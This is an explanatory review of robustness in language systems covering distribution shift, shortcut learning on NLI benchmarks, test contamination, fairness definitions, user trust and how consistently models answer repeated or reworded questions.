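# Robustness in Language Systems: Consistent Performance, Fairness and User Trust

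## What do robustness, fairness and trust mean for a language system?

A language system is software that takes in text or speech and returns a label, an answer or an action. Examples include spam filters, translation programs and chatbots built on large language models, which are general-purpose models that learn from very large collections of text. Developers usually report a system's quality as its average accuracy, the share of all test cases it gets right, regardless of their source. Robustness, a separate property, is how well that performance holds up when the data, wording, context or user changes.

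Two imaginary systems show why average accuracy is not enough. System A is right 90% of the time for everyone. System B is right 92% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 72% of the time for the other tenth. Suppose 1,000 people use each system and each person asks one question.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the larger group (900 people) | 90% | 92% |
| Accuracy for the smaller group (100 people) | 90% | 72% |
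| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers in total | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers to the smaller group | 10 | 28 |

The smaller group might be speakers of a dialect, or people writing in their second language. System B gives them wrong answers almost three times as often as system A does, but it is slightly more accurate for everyone else. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy for the group on which a system does worst, is 90% for A and 72% for B. Researchers use the term "representation disparity" for B's combination of low average error and high error for a small group.

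### Average error depends on who is asking

Statisticians call average error the expected error, or risk. Let x be an input, y the right answer to it and f(x) the system's answer. The risk is then

R(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from D

where D is a distribution: a description of which inputs turn up and how often. If the users fall into groups, the risk is each group's error rate times its share of the users, added up. For system B that is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.10.

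Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training data, so a group with few examples has little weight. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the worst average error over a set of possible data mixtures or groups.

The shares in the sum describe the users, not the system. If the smaller group grows to half of all users and accuracy within each group stays the same, system B's average falls to 82% while system A's remains 90%. If the smaller group shrinks to a twentieth of users, B's average rises to 91% and B looks better than A. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the text in a system's training or test data and the text it processes in use.

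### New data and edited inputs

Most research on robustness examines either performance under distribution shift or whether answers hold when someone edits the input without changing its meaning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of natural language processing, puts both under one definition. Researchers train a model f on data from a distribution D and test it on data from a different distribution D′. Its robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y′ for cases (x′, y′) from D′. Studies differ in where D′ comes from.

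Sometimes D′ occurs naturally. Wang and colleagues list differences in grammar errors, dialects, speakers and languages, as well as new datasets for the same task in another subject area. In other studies, testers build D′ by perturbation, which means making a small edit to each input and checking whether the output changes. The edit may be a typing error, a synonym, a paraphrase or a distracting extra sentence. In adversarial tests, they search for the edit that does the most damage. Other tests use the sort of variation that ordinary users produce. Success on one kind of D′ may not carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, for image models, robustness to artificial changes gave little or no protection against natural ones, and they considered the question underexplored for text.

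An edit to a test input can change its meaning without changing the correct answer. For the question "Is 17 a prime number?", a paraphrase preserves both the meaning and the answer. Adding a sentence about the history of arithmetic changes the content of the input but not the answer. Changing 17 to 18 changes both, so a robust system should change its answer. A system that always said yes would answer paraphrases consistently but fail this last test, which is why Wang and colleagues want testers to use both edits that preserve the answer and edits that change it.

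They also cite one set of tests in which a significant portion of the supposedly harmless edits produced examples with a different right answer, or one on which human raters disagreed. A model that changes its answer to such an example has not necessarily failed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a safeguard in which each meaning-preserving test item must keep the original numbers and correct answer, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. This helps, though the second model can also make mistakes.

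A "small" change to a text is hard to define. Counting changed words works for typing errors, but a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a distance that compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. This distance depends on the model that produces the representations, and different models can give different results for the same two texts, especially in narrow specialist fields.

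Many of the changes a deployed system encounters are variations in context, which are changes in wording, format, earlier conversation or stated user details that should not change the right answer. Whether a detail should change the answer depends on the question. For example, a user's age is irrelevant to a question about spelling but may determine the right dose of a medicine.

### Competing definitions of robustness

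Robustness has no agreed definition. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2024), a review of around 370 papers from across machine learning, found the concept ill-defined. The general definition it reports is "insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters", where parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. This definition concerns errors inside the model, whereas most tests of language systems change the model's input. The 2025 survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* repeats the definition, then turns to changed data distributions and perturbed inputs.

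Another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), starts from a similar idea to Wang and colleagues' but formally defines robustness more broadly, as the degree to which a model's output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes or comes from a new distribution. Because of the word "or", a system whose answers stay the same but are wrong can count as robust under this definition, whereas Wang and colleagues' robust accuracy requires the output to be correct.

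The two surveys also lead to different measures of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right on D′. Kumar and Mishra include measures of decline, such as the drop in accuracy from a standard test set to a harder one. These measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one system falls from 95% to 85% on the harder set and another scores 60% on both. The first is more robust if judged by robust accuracy, while the second is more robust if judged by the drop.

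Kumar and Mishra's working definition of robustness is broad. It covers consistent performance, reliability and adherence to intended behaviour, and it counts accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness as parts of that behaviour. This is a sensible checklist for someone about to release a product. It is less useful for studying whether robustness brings fairness, because a model that treats people unfairly would already have failed the definition. That question is meaningful only if robustness and fairness have separate definitions and measurements.

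These ideas are easiest to apply when the answers come from a fixed list. *LANTERN* (2026) therefore treats multiple-choice and free-text answers separately. When a model picks from set options, robustness means continuing to pick the correct one. When it writes freely, the response has to keep the key information and stick to the task, and someone has to judge whether two differently worded responses do that equally well. Wang and colleagues considered robustness less well defined for generated text because there was no dependable measure of the text's quality.

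### Consistent answers can be wrong

Consistency means giving the same or equally good answers to equivalent inputs. The review *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) describes it as using language similarly in similar settings, or avoiding contradictions. Neither description requires the answers to be true.

The consistency rate, one of the measures that Kumar and Mishra describe, measures how often a model's answers agree, regardless of whether they are correct. A tester puts the same multiple-choice question to a model in, say, ten wordings and counts how many of the 45 possible pairs of answers agree. If nine answers are B and one is C, then 36 pairs agree and the rate is 0.8, whether the right answer is B, C or D.

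Repetition can matter even when the wording stays fixed, because many models give varying output to identical input. Two versions of system A could both have 90% accuracy. The first answers the same 90% of questions correctly every time and always fails the rest. The second has an independent 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Nobody could tell them apart from a single run, but they differ on pass^k, the probability that a model answers correctly on all k attempts. With five attempts, the first version still scores 90%, while the second scores 0.9^5, or about 59%.

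Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and they average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the result repeats. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

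Their robustness score has a similar feature. It divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, and caps the result at 1. An agent that completes 30% of tasks before and after a rewording scores 1, while one that drops from 95% to 85% scores about 0.89. The ratio also compares totals, not individual tasks, so an agent would score 1 if it succeeded at one half of the tasks in the original wording and only the other half after the rewording.

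Rabanser and colleagues do this deliberately to separate reliability from capability, and with good reason, because people can plan around an agent that always fails at the same known tasks much more easily than around one that fails at random. The scores are meant to be read alongside accuracy and mislead only when someone reads them alone. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, by contrast, uses a main metric that doesn't match its own definition. It defines robustness as preserving correct behaviour, but the metric measures how much a model's outputs change after a small edit, so a model that returned the same useless sentence to everybody would show no change.

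### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Group fairness is equality between groups in a chosen measure. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for every pair of groups G and G′. Here M is the chosen measure, such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms, and ε is the largest gap that counts as acceptable. If M is accuracy, system A has a gap of zero. System B has a gap of 0.20 and fails unless somebody is willing to set ε that high.

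Gallegos and colleagues call the choice of the measure M subjective and contextual, and *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that there is little agreement on how to set ε in practice. It also argues that the usual measures suit numerical outputs, while long written answers are harder to reduce to a number. For example, a comparison of accuracy would find no gap between two accurate replies to a question about careers, even if one user got a full, encouraging answer and the other got a brief one.

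A system can be equally accurate for broad groups even when its accuracy varies within them. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for younger women and older men, and 85% of the time for older women and younger men, with equal numbers in all four groups. Women and men both average 90%, and so do the young and the old. The condition holds for sex and for age, even though accuracy is 10 points lower for half of the users than for the other half. It also holds for a system that is right 72% of the time for everybody, but moving from system B to that one would close the gap without improving accuracy for anyone.

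Individual fairness starts from people and not from categories. It requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects get alike outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it this form:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. The letters have new meanings here. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x gets each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. The distance d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the task at hand. Suppose two job applicants are 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and a system recommends the first for interview with probability 0.70. On the simplest choice of D, its probability for the second must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. The inequality also limits how fast outputs may change as inputs change, which gives it a formal kinship with robustness.

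Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the distance d, which Dwork and colleagues describe as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted the distance to be public and open to argument, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. For a chatbot, whoever chooses d would have to decide whether two people who ask the same question in different dialects are at distance zero. The condition also sets no standard for quality, so a system that gives everyone the same bad answer meets it.

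Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. Dwork and colleagues give examples in which groups receive positive decisions in proportion to their numbers but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly, as when a business deliberately picks the wrong members of a minority. They also prove that treating similar people similarly produces equal group outcomes only when the groups are close together under the metric d.

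### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is what users believe about a system, trustworthiness is whether it deserves that belief, and reliance is whether they act on its output. The three often don't match. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that predates modern language models, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour, and holds that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Reliance also depends on workload and on people's confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on.

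Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, which can lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which can lead to disuse. They describe failures of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

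Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat trustworthiness as a system's ability to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose secretly making the system better or worse and checking whether users' trust changes. If people trust a program because its interface looks expensive, making its predictions worse won't change their trust.

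They imagine a credit-scoring model whose overall accuracy is no better than chance, but which is more likely to be correct for certain sub-populations. A user needs to know this pattern, not just the overall accuracy, to tell when to believe the model. Similarly, system B's advertised accuracy of 90% is 18 points too high for the smaller group and 2 points too low for everyone else.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Appropriate reliance means that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A person who accepts everything system A says will be right 90% of the time, which may well be better than they would do alone, but this doesn't show that they can spot the other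 10%. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found a similar pattern among students, who trusted human instructors more but relied more on AI, partly because social barriers made it harder to ask a person.

### Who decides to use the system

An individual decides whether to accept an answer and whether to come back. Retention, the share of users who keep using a system, measures the second decision. An organisation decides whether to deploy the system, usually from test results and averages over many customers, while an individual has only their own conversations. An organisation that looked only at the average would miss the difference between systems A and B, which someone in B's smaller group might notice within a week.

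The risks differ too. Jacovi and colleagues write mainly about individual users, and their credit example has two. A loan officer who uses the score risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate than they deserve. The applicant may have had no say in the use of the model, so going through with the application is poor evidence that they trust it.

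Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full service, and stricter ones where no person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. So a company can reasonably refuse to deploy a system that individuals are happy to use. It can also keep one that they dislike if they have no alternative.

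### The two assumed links

Making a language system more consistent may also make it fairer. Groups of users differ in dialect, spelling and phrasing, so a system whose answers did not depend on these differences should serve them more equally. Wang and colleagues describe fairness research as closely connected to work on natural distribution shift. Kumar and Mishra count fairness as a part of robustness, but warn that improving one part may harm another. Testing whether consistency improves fairness requires a separate measurement of the gap between groups, before and after a change that makes the system more consistent. If the gap narrows, the test must also show whether the worst-served group gets better answers or everyone else gets worse ones.

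The other assumption is that inconsistent or unequal performance drives users away. Rabanser and colleagues state that inconsistent approvals or denials erode user trust, and *Consistency in Language Models* calls consistent output essential for systems that people can trust and depend on. But before people leave because of inconsistency, they have to notice it, which is difficult for someone who asks each question once. They then have to think less of the system, rely on it less, and have an alternative. Neither a survey of attitudes, which measures opinion, nor a count of returning users, which measures whether people stay, covers the whole sequence.

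## How far does accuracy fall on text unlike the training data?

How much accuracy a language system loses on new text depends on what has changed from the training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (Michel, 2021) sorts these changes by the part of the data they affect. Here, p(x) is how often a text x appears, and p(y | x) is the probability that y is its correct label.

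When the topics or sources are new, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a translation system trained mostly on news articles may have to translate social media comments. A good translation of a given sentence is still the same, but the comments are full of slang, abbreviations and typing errors that are rare in the news.

The mix of cases can also change. Suppose a spam filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of genuine mail. If half of the test messages are spam, 90% of the messages it flags are spam. In an inbox where only 5% of messages are spam, that figure falls to 32%, although the filter's average accuracy is 90% in both places. This kind of change in how common each label is is called label shift. When the proportions of subject areas or groups of people change, the term is sub-population shift, as when system B's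 average changed with the size of its smaller group.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same text needs a different label. The word "queer" can be an insult from one speaker and an ordinary self-description from another, and a toxicity filter that receives only the text may be unable to tell which is meant. Meanings also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion and later became slang for something good. More training data from the old period won't help, because the old labels are now wrong.

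### How a model learns a shortcut

A model can also fail on new text that contains no unfamiliar words. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers built two widely used training sets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

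Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits left clues to the correct label in the hypotheses they wrote. For example, one worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict something, so words like "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of a contradiction. A simple classifier that received only the hypotheses got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

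Models learn such a clue as a shortcut because linking "never" with contradiction gets many training examples right, and the exceptions add very little to the average error. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes an MNLI training set in which only 1,521 of 206,175 examples (0.7%) are entailments containing a negation word. The shortcut also works on the standard test set, which comes from the same kind of crowd work, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem. The shortcut fails on text whose writers used "never" for other reasons.

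Word overlap is another such clue. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the training examples it applies to. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, and a model could handle those with the negation shortcut.

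They then built HANS, a test in which the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the right answer on exactly half of the examples. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. A model that followed these rules would score near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other. BERT, then one of the best language models, had scored 84% on MNLI.

| What the rule treats as entailed | Example where the rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
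|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any run of adjacent words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Accuracy falls partly because the sentences are harder. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on both halves of HANS, so difficulty can't explain BERT's lopsided results. BERT's design also allowed it to learn the right distinctions. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of the test.

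That remedy was less general than it looks. In a further experiment, they left some sentence types out of the added examples, and BERT misclassified every entailment with a passive premise. The passive examples that remained were mostly non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

*UNMASK* (2026) reproduced the original failure with BERT, which after standard training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS cases where word overlap points to the wrong answer. Newer models still depend on such cues, but much less. The deductive reasoning test in *JustLogic* (2025, since updated) contains an accidental overlap clue, and a rule using only that clue scores 72%. On the questions the rule gets wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.2%, compared with 88.8% overall. The older GPT-4o dropped further, from 65.6% to 55.1%.

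### The state of robustness in 2024

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024) asked whether bigger models had already solved these problems. They went through 177 research papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairings of a training set with a test set. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, which means they trained existing models further for a single task. For some tests they also used other models, such as Mistral-7B, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

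They ran four kinds of test:

- data from other sources, together with "challenge sets" such as HANS that target known weaknesses;
- CheckLists, which are batteries of simple tests for single skills such as handling negation;
- contrast sets, which group nearly identical examples that have different right answers;
- adversarial edits.

Fourteen of the pairings that used data from another source were uninformative. In each, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. For example, the model T5-11B learned to classify opinions from film reviews and scored 96.0% on those reviews and 97.5% on Yelp reviews of businesses. A researcher who tested a new method only on pairings like this would have almost no failures to fix.

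Other tests still showed large gaps. Gupta and colleagues looked at models with at least 85% accuracy on familiar data and reported the best result on each challenge set. The best scores on the three rounds of ANLI, a set of NLI examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. The best score on pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning was 50.9%, 42 points below the same model's accuracy on familiar pairs. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% on the general overlap cases but only about 70% on the cases for each of the two narrower rules.

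Every model trained to spot duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, yet none reached 95% accuracy on even half of the CheckList tests. Larger models generally did better, but on several tests accuracy dropped by 10 points from one size to the next. On most contrast sets, Flan-T5-11B got every example in a group right far less often than its accuracy on the original examples would suggest.

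The usual way of evaluating adversarial edits overstated how often they succeeded. By that method, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms succeeded on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that GPT-2 XL had classified correctly. When Gupta and colleagues counted only edits that left the right answer unchanged and escaped an automatic detector, the figure fell to 6%. This comparison favours the detector, which had been trained on edits from that same attack. Still, for most of the attacks on MNLI, about 40% of the edits had changed the right answer, so the earlier success rates were clearly too high.

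The study left out commercial models and those with hundreds of billions of parameters, so it is good evidence about fine-tuned models of moderate size as of 2024 but weak evidence about today's chatbots. One of its smaller experiments suggests that the training data is a cause. After training on WANLI, a higher-quality NLI set, T5-11B no longer failed on any part of HANS, although its accuracy on familiar data was only 78.3%.

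### What counts as new text for a large language model?

These studies could separate familiar text from new text because the researchers knew which examples they had used for fine-tuning. Developers first pretrain large language models on huge collections of text, and often don't disclose the contents. A legal contract or a forum post may be unlike most of this text and still resemble thousands of documents in it. "Out of distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data, therefore has no clear boundary for these models.

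Test questions may also appear in the training data, perhaps with their answers, which is called test-data leakage or contamination. Wang and colleagues cite evidence from before the current generation of chatbots that several question-answering benchmarks had substantial overlap between training and test data, and that many models did much worse on questions they could not have memorised.

Leakage is hard to rule out. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of detecting it on the OPT and OLMo2 model families, with mostly inconclusive results. OLMo2's training data is public, but searching so much text was harder than they expected.

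A common check compares a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. A sharp drop suggests that memory helped with the older material. *Test of Time* (2025) tested this check with two sets of questions made from the same research papers. Accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions in the papers' own words, but showed no such fall on questions that a language model had written from the papers, perhaps because the rewriting had disguised the source. So the absence of a drop doesn't prove that the test material was missing from the training data.

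*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) takes a different approach and damages the test questions. It removes all the nouns or all the verbs from NLI examples and measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains:

R = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (accuracy before removal − chance)

A high R is suspicious here because much of the information needed for the answer has been removed. The model may be using a shortcut or remembering the test, though it may also be making reasonable guesses from the remaining words. The table gives R with the nouns removed. RTE is another NLI test, and RoBERTa is an older, smaller model that the researchers used in fine-tuned form.

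| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

On MNLI, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.5% to about 60%, which means it kept more than half of its advantage. The large models kept less than RoBERTa did, so they seem to depend less on whatever remains after the removal. On RTE, however, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept more than RoBERTa. On ANLI, which was designed to defeat easy cues, all four models kept only about a quarter. High scores on MNLI are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than equally high scores on ANLI.

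### Events after the training cutoff

Reports of events after training ended are still clearly new to a model. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) took models trained on text from one year and tested them on text from other years. Loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was lowest when the two years were close together. It rose more when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. Deployed models are always in the harder situation, with older training text, because their users write after the training data was collected.

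Unfamiliar text can harm performance on a practical task far more than a slight rise in loss would suggest. *HALLMARK* (2026) had models check whether citations referred to real papers. The share of genuine citations wrongly flagged by GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick was 35 to 62 percentage points higher for recent papers. None of these is now its developer's best model, but any model that treats unfamiliar titles as fake will have the same problem with papers published after its training cutoff.

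A later training cutoff was not enough to prevent models from wrongly flagging genuine recent citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar cutoffs, but Pro wrongly flagged 25% of these citations and Flash almost 60%. Qwen3-235B had the latest cutoff of any non-Anthropic model tested, yet its false-alarm rate was among the highest. *HALLMARK* attributes most of the difference to later stages of training, which affect whether a model expresses uncertainty.

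A model's knowledge cutoff is also imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated events and found several partial cutoffs within a single model, because different stages of training add knowledge from different periods. The cutoff dates that developers declared sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or years.

Further training on recent text helps a little. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then asked them about events later than anything in the new training text. It scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. Five of the six improved, and the average gain was 0.028. OLMo2-7B improved the most, by 0.059, from 0.463 to 0.522. The new text could not have contained the answers, so the gain must come from more current background knowledge.

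Accuracy can fall when the right answer changes, as happens in medicine. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, describes earlier tests of eight major models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions where new evidence had overturned the accepted answer. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the latest answer, and the models often gave the old one, which is more common in the published literature. A patient would find this kind of error hard to spot because older sources would confirm it.

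### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

A model's accuracy on text like its training data is usually a rough guide to its accuracy on other text. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of SNLI or MNLI and tested each on seven other natural language inference (NLI) datasets. Models that did well on the familiar data tended to do well on the other datasets, but every model did poorly on at least one. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI. It scored 49.7% on PAWS, which scrambles words to make misleading pairs and where guessing would give 50%.

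They also asked whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another once accuracy on familiar data is taken into account. They tested each model at many points during its training and fitted a curve f that predicts its score on a new dataset from its score on the familiar one. What is left over is

e = actual score on the new dataset − f(score on the familiar dataset)

Models that did unexpectedly well on one out-of-distribution dataset, such as HANS, did not consistently do so on another, such as ANLI. The correlation between the same two datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The main results used only 128 training examples, so scores varied a lot between runs, which may hide some weaker patterns. Still, the result is a good reason not to call a model robust because it passed one out-of-distribution test.

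Two models can score about the same on familiar data and very differently elsewhere. In the HANS experiments, extra training examples barely changed BERT's score on MNLI, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but raised its average on HANS from about 55% to 100%. Rankings can also reverse from one dataset to another. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that fine-tuned RoBERTa outscored GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, by 87.8% to 81.5% on MNLI. On ANLI, GPT-4o scored 71.4% and a larger version of RoBERTa scored 56.1%.

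Accuracy fell from 100% to zero in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), which used artificial tasks so that the researchers could control exactly what was familiar. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B both scored 100% on tasks like those in their training. When the test combined familiar steps in a new way, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%, and both scored zero on wholly new tasks. Only exact matches counted and the training was deliberately narrow, so these scores don't indicate how well a general chatbot would handle ordinary questions. They do show that a model can score perfectly on familiar tasks and still fail almost every time when the same steps are combined differently.

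Scores can also change because the new text is easier or harder. T5-11B did better on Yelp reviews than on the film reviews it had trained on, probably because opinions in Yelp reviews are easier to classify, and both people and models scored lower on HANS than on MNLI. Testing people on both datasets, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy should fall because of difficulty alone. Few of the newer studies include this test, so the drops they report are hard to compare.

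## How much do answers change with wording, context and repetition?

Even when a question contains nothing unfamiliar, a language model's answer can change if someone repeats the question, rewords it, spreads it over several messages or adds it to a long document. Repetition is the simplest case because the input stays the same.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools. Of the questions, 228 are text only and 316 include an image. The text tasks include sorting lists, reversing strings of letters and following simple rules about the form of an answer. One image task is to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

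The prompts form 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that need the same skill and should be equally hard. Some variants change the question, not just its wording. In one family, the original prompt shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word, while the variants ask about the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. The right answers differ, so a model that gave the same answer each time would fail.

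### From one correct answer to sixteen

The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. The probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k, whereas pass^k, as before, requires all k to be correct. Kelly and colleagues estimate both from the six runs. If c of the six are correct and someone picks four of them at random, then

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

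pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in five runs out of six. Its pass@1 is 83%. Any four runs include a correct one, so its pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible choices leave out the wrong run, so its pass^4 is 33%.

The family measures cover 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the 16 is correct. Family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 are correct, calculated by multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four prompts. If the model got three prompts right every time and the fourth five times out of six, the family's pass^4 is therefore 33%.

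| Model, at its highest tested reasoning setting | One attempt | All four attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
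| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family had to succeed. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on whole families. A few of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer, and counting those as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

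All of the top five models scored 100% on family pass@4. Kelly and colleagues infer from this that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. That reading is generous, because a model needs only one success in 16 attempts to pass a family, even if it fails one of the four prompts every time. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs.

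### Why GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92% and not 70%

If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a family would succeed about 70% of the time (0.978^16). In fact, all 16 succeeded in 92.4% of families.

Most of the difference arises because it tends to fail on the same prompts. If attempts were independent, its pass^4 would be 0.978^4, or 91.5%, but it was 97.5%. Its pass@4 was almost the same, at 97.9%, so it failed roughly 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time and got almost all the rest right every time. Repeating a prompt therefore added hardly any new chances to fail, and the 16 attempts amounted to about four separate tests.

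Results on the four prompts in a family were nearly independent. If each prompt had an independent 97.5% chance of success, all four would succeed 0.975^4, or about 90%, of the time, only 2 points below the actual score. If failing one prompt made a model much more likely to fail the others in the family, the failures would be concentrated in fewer families and the score would be higher. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed prompt.

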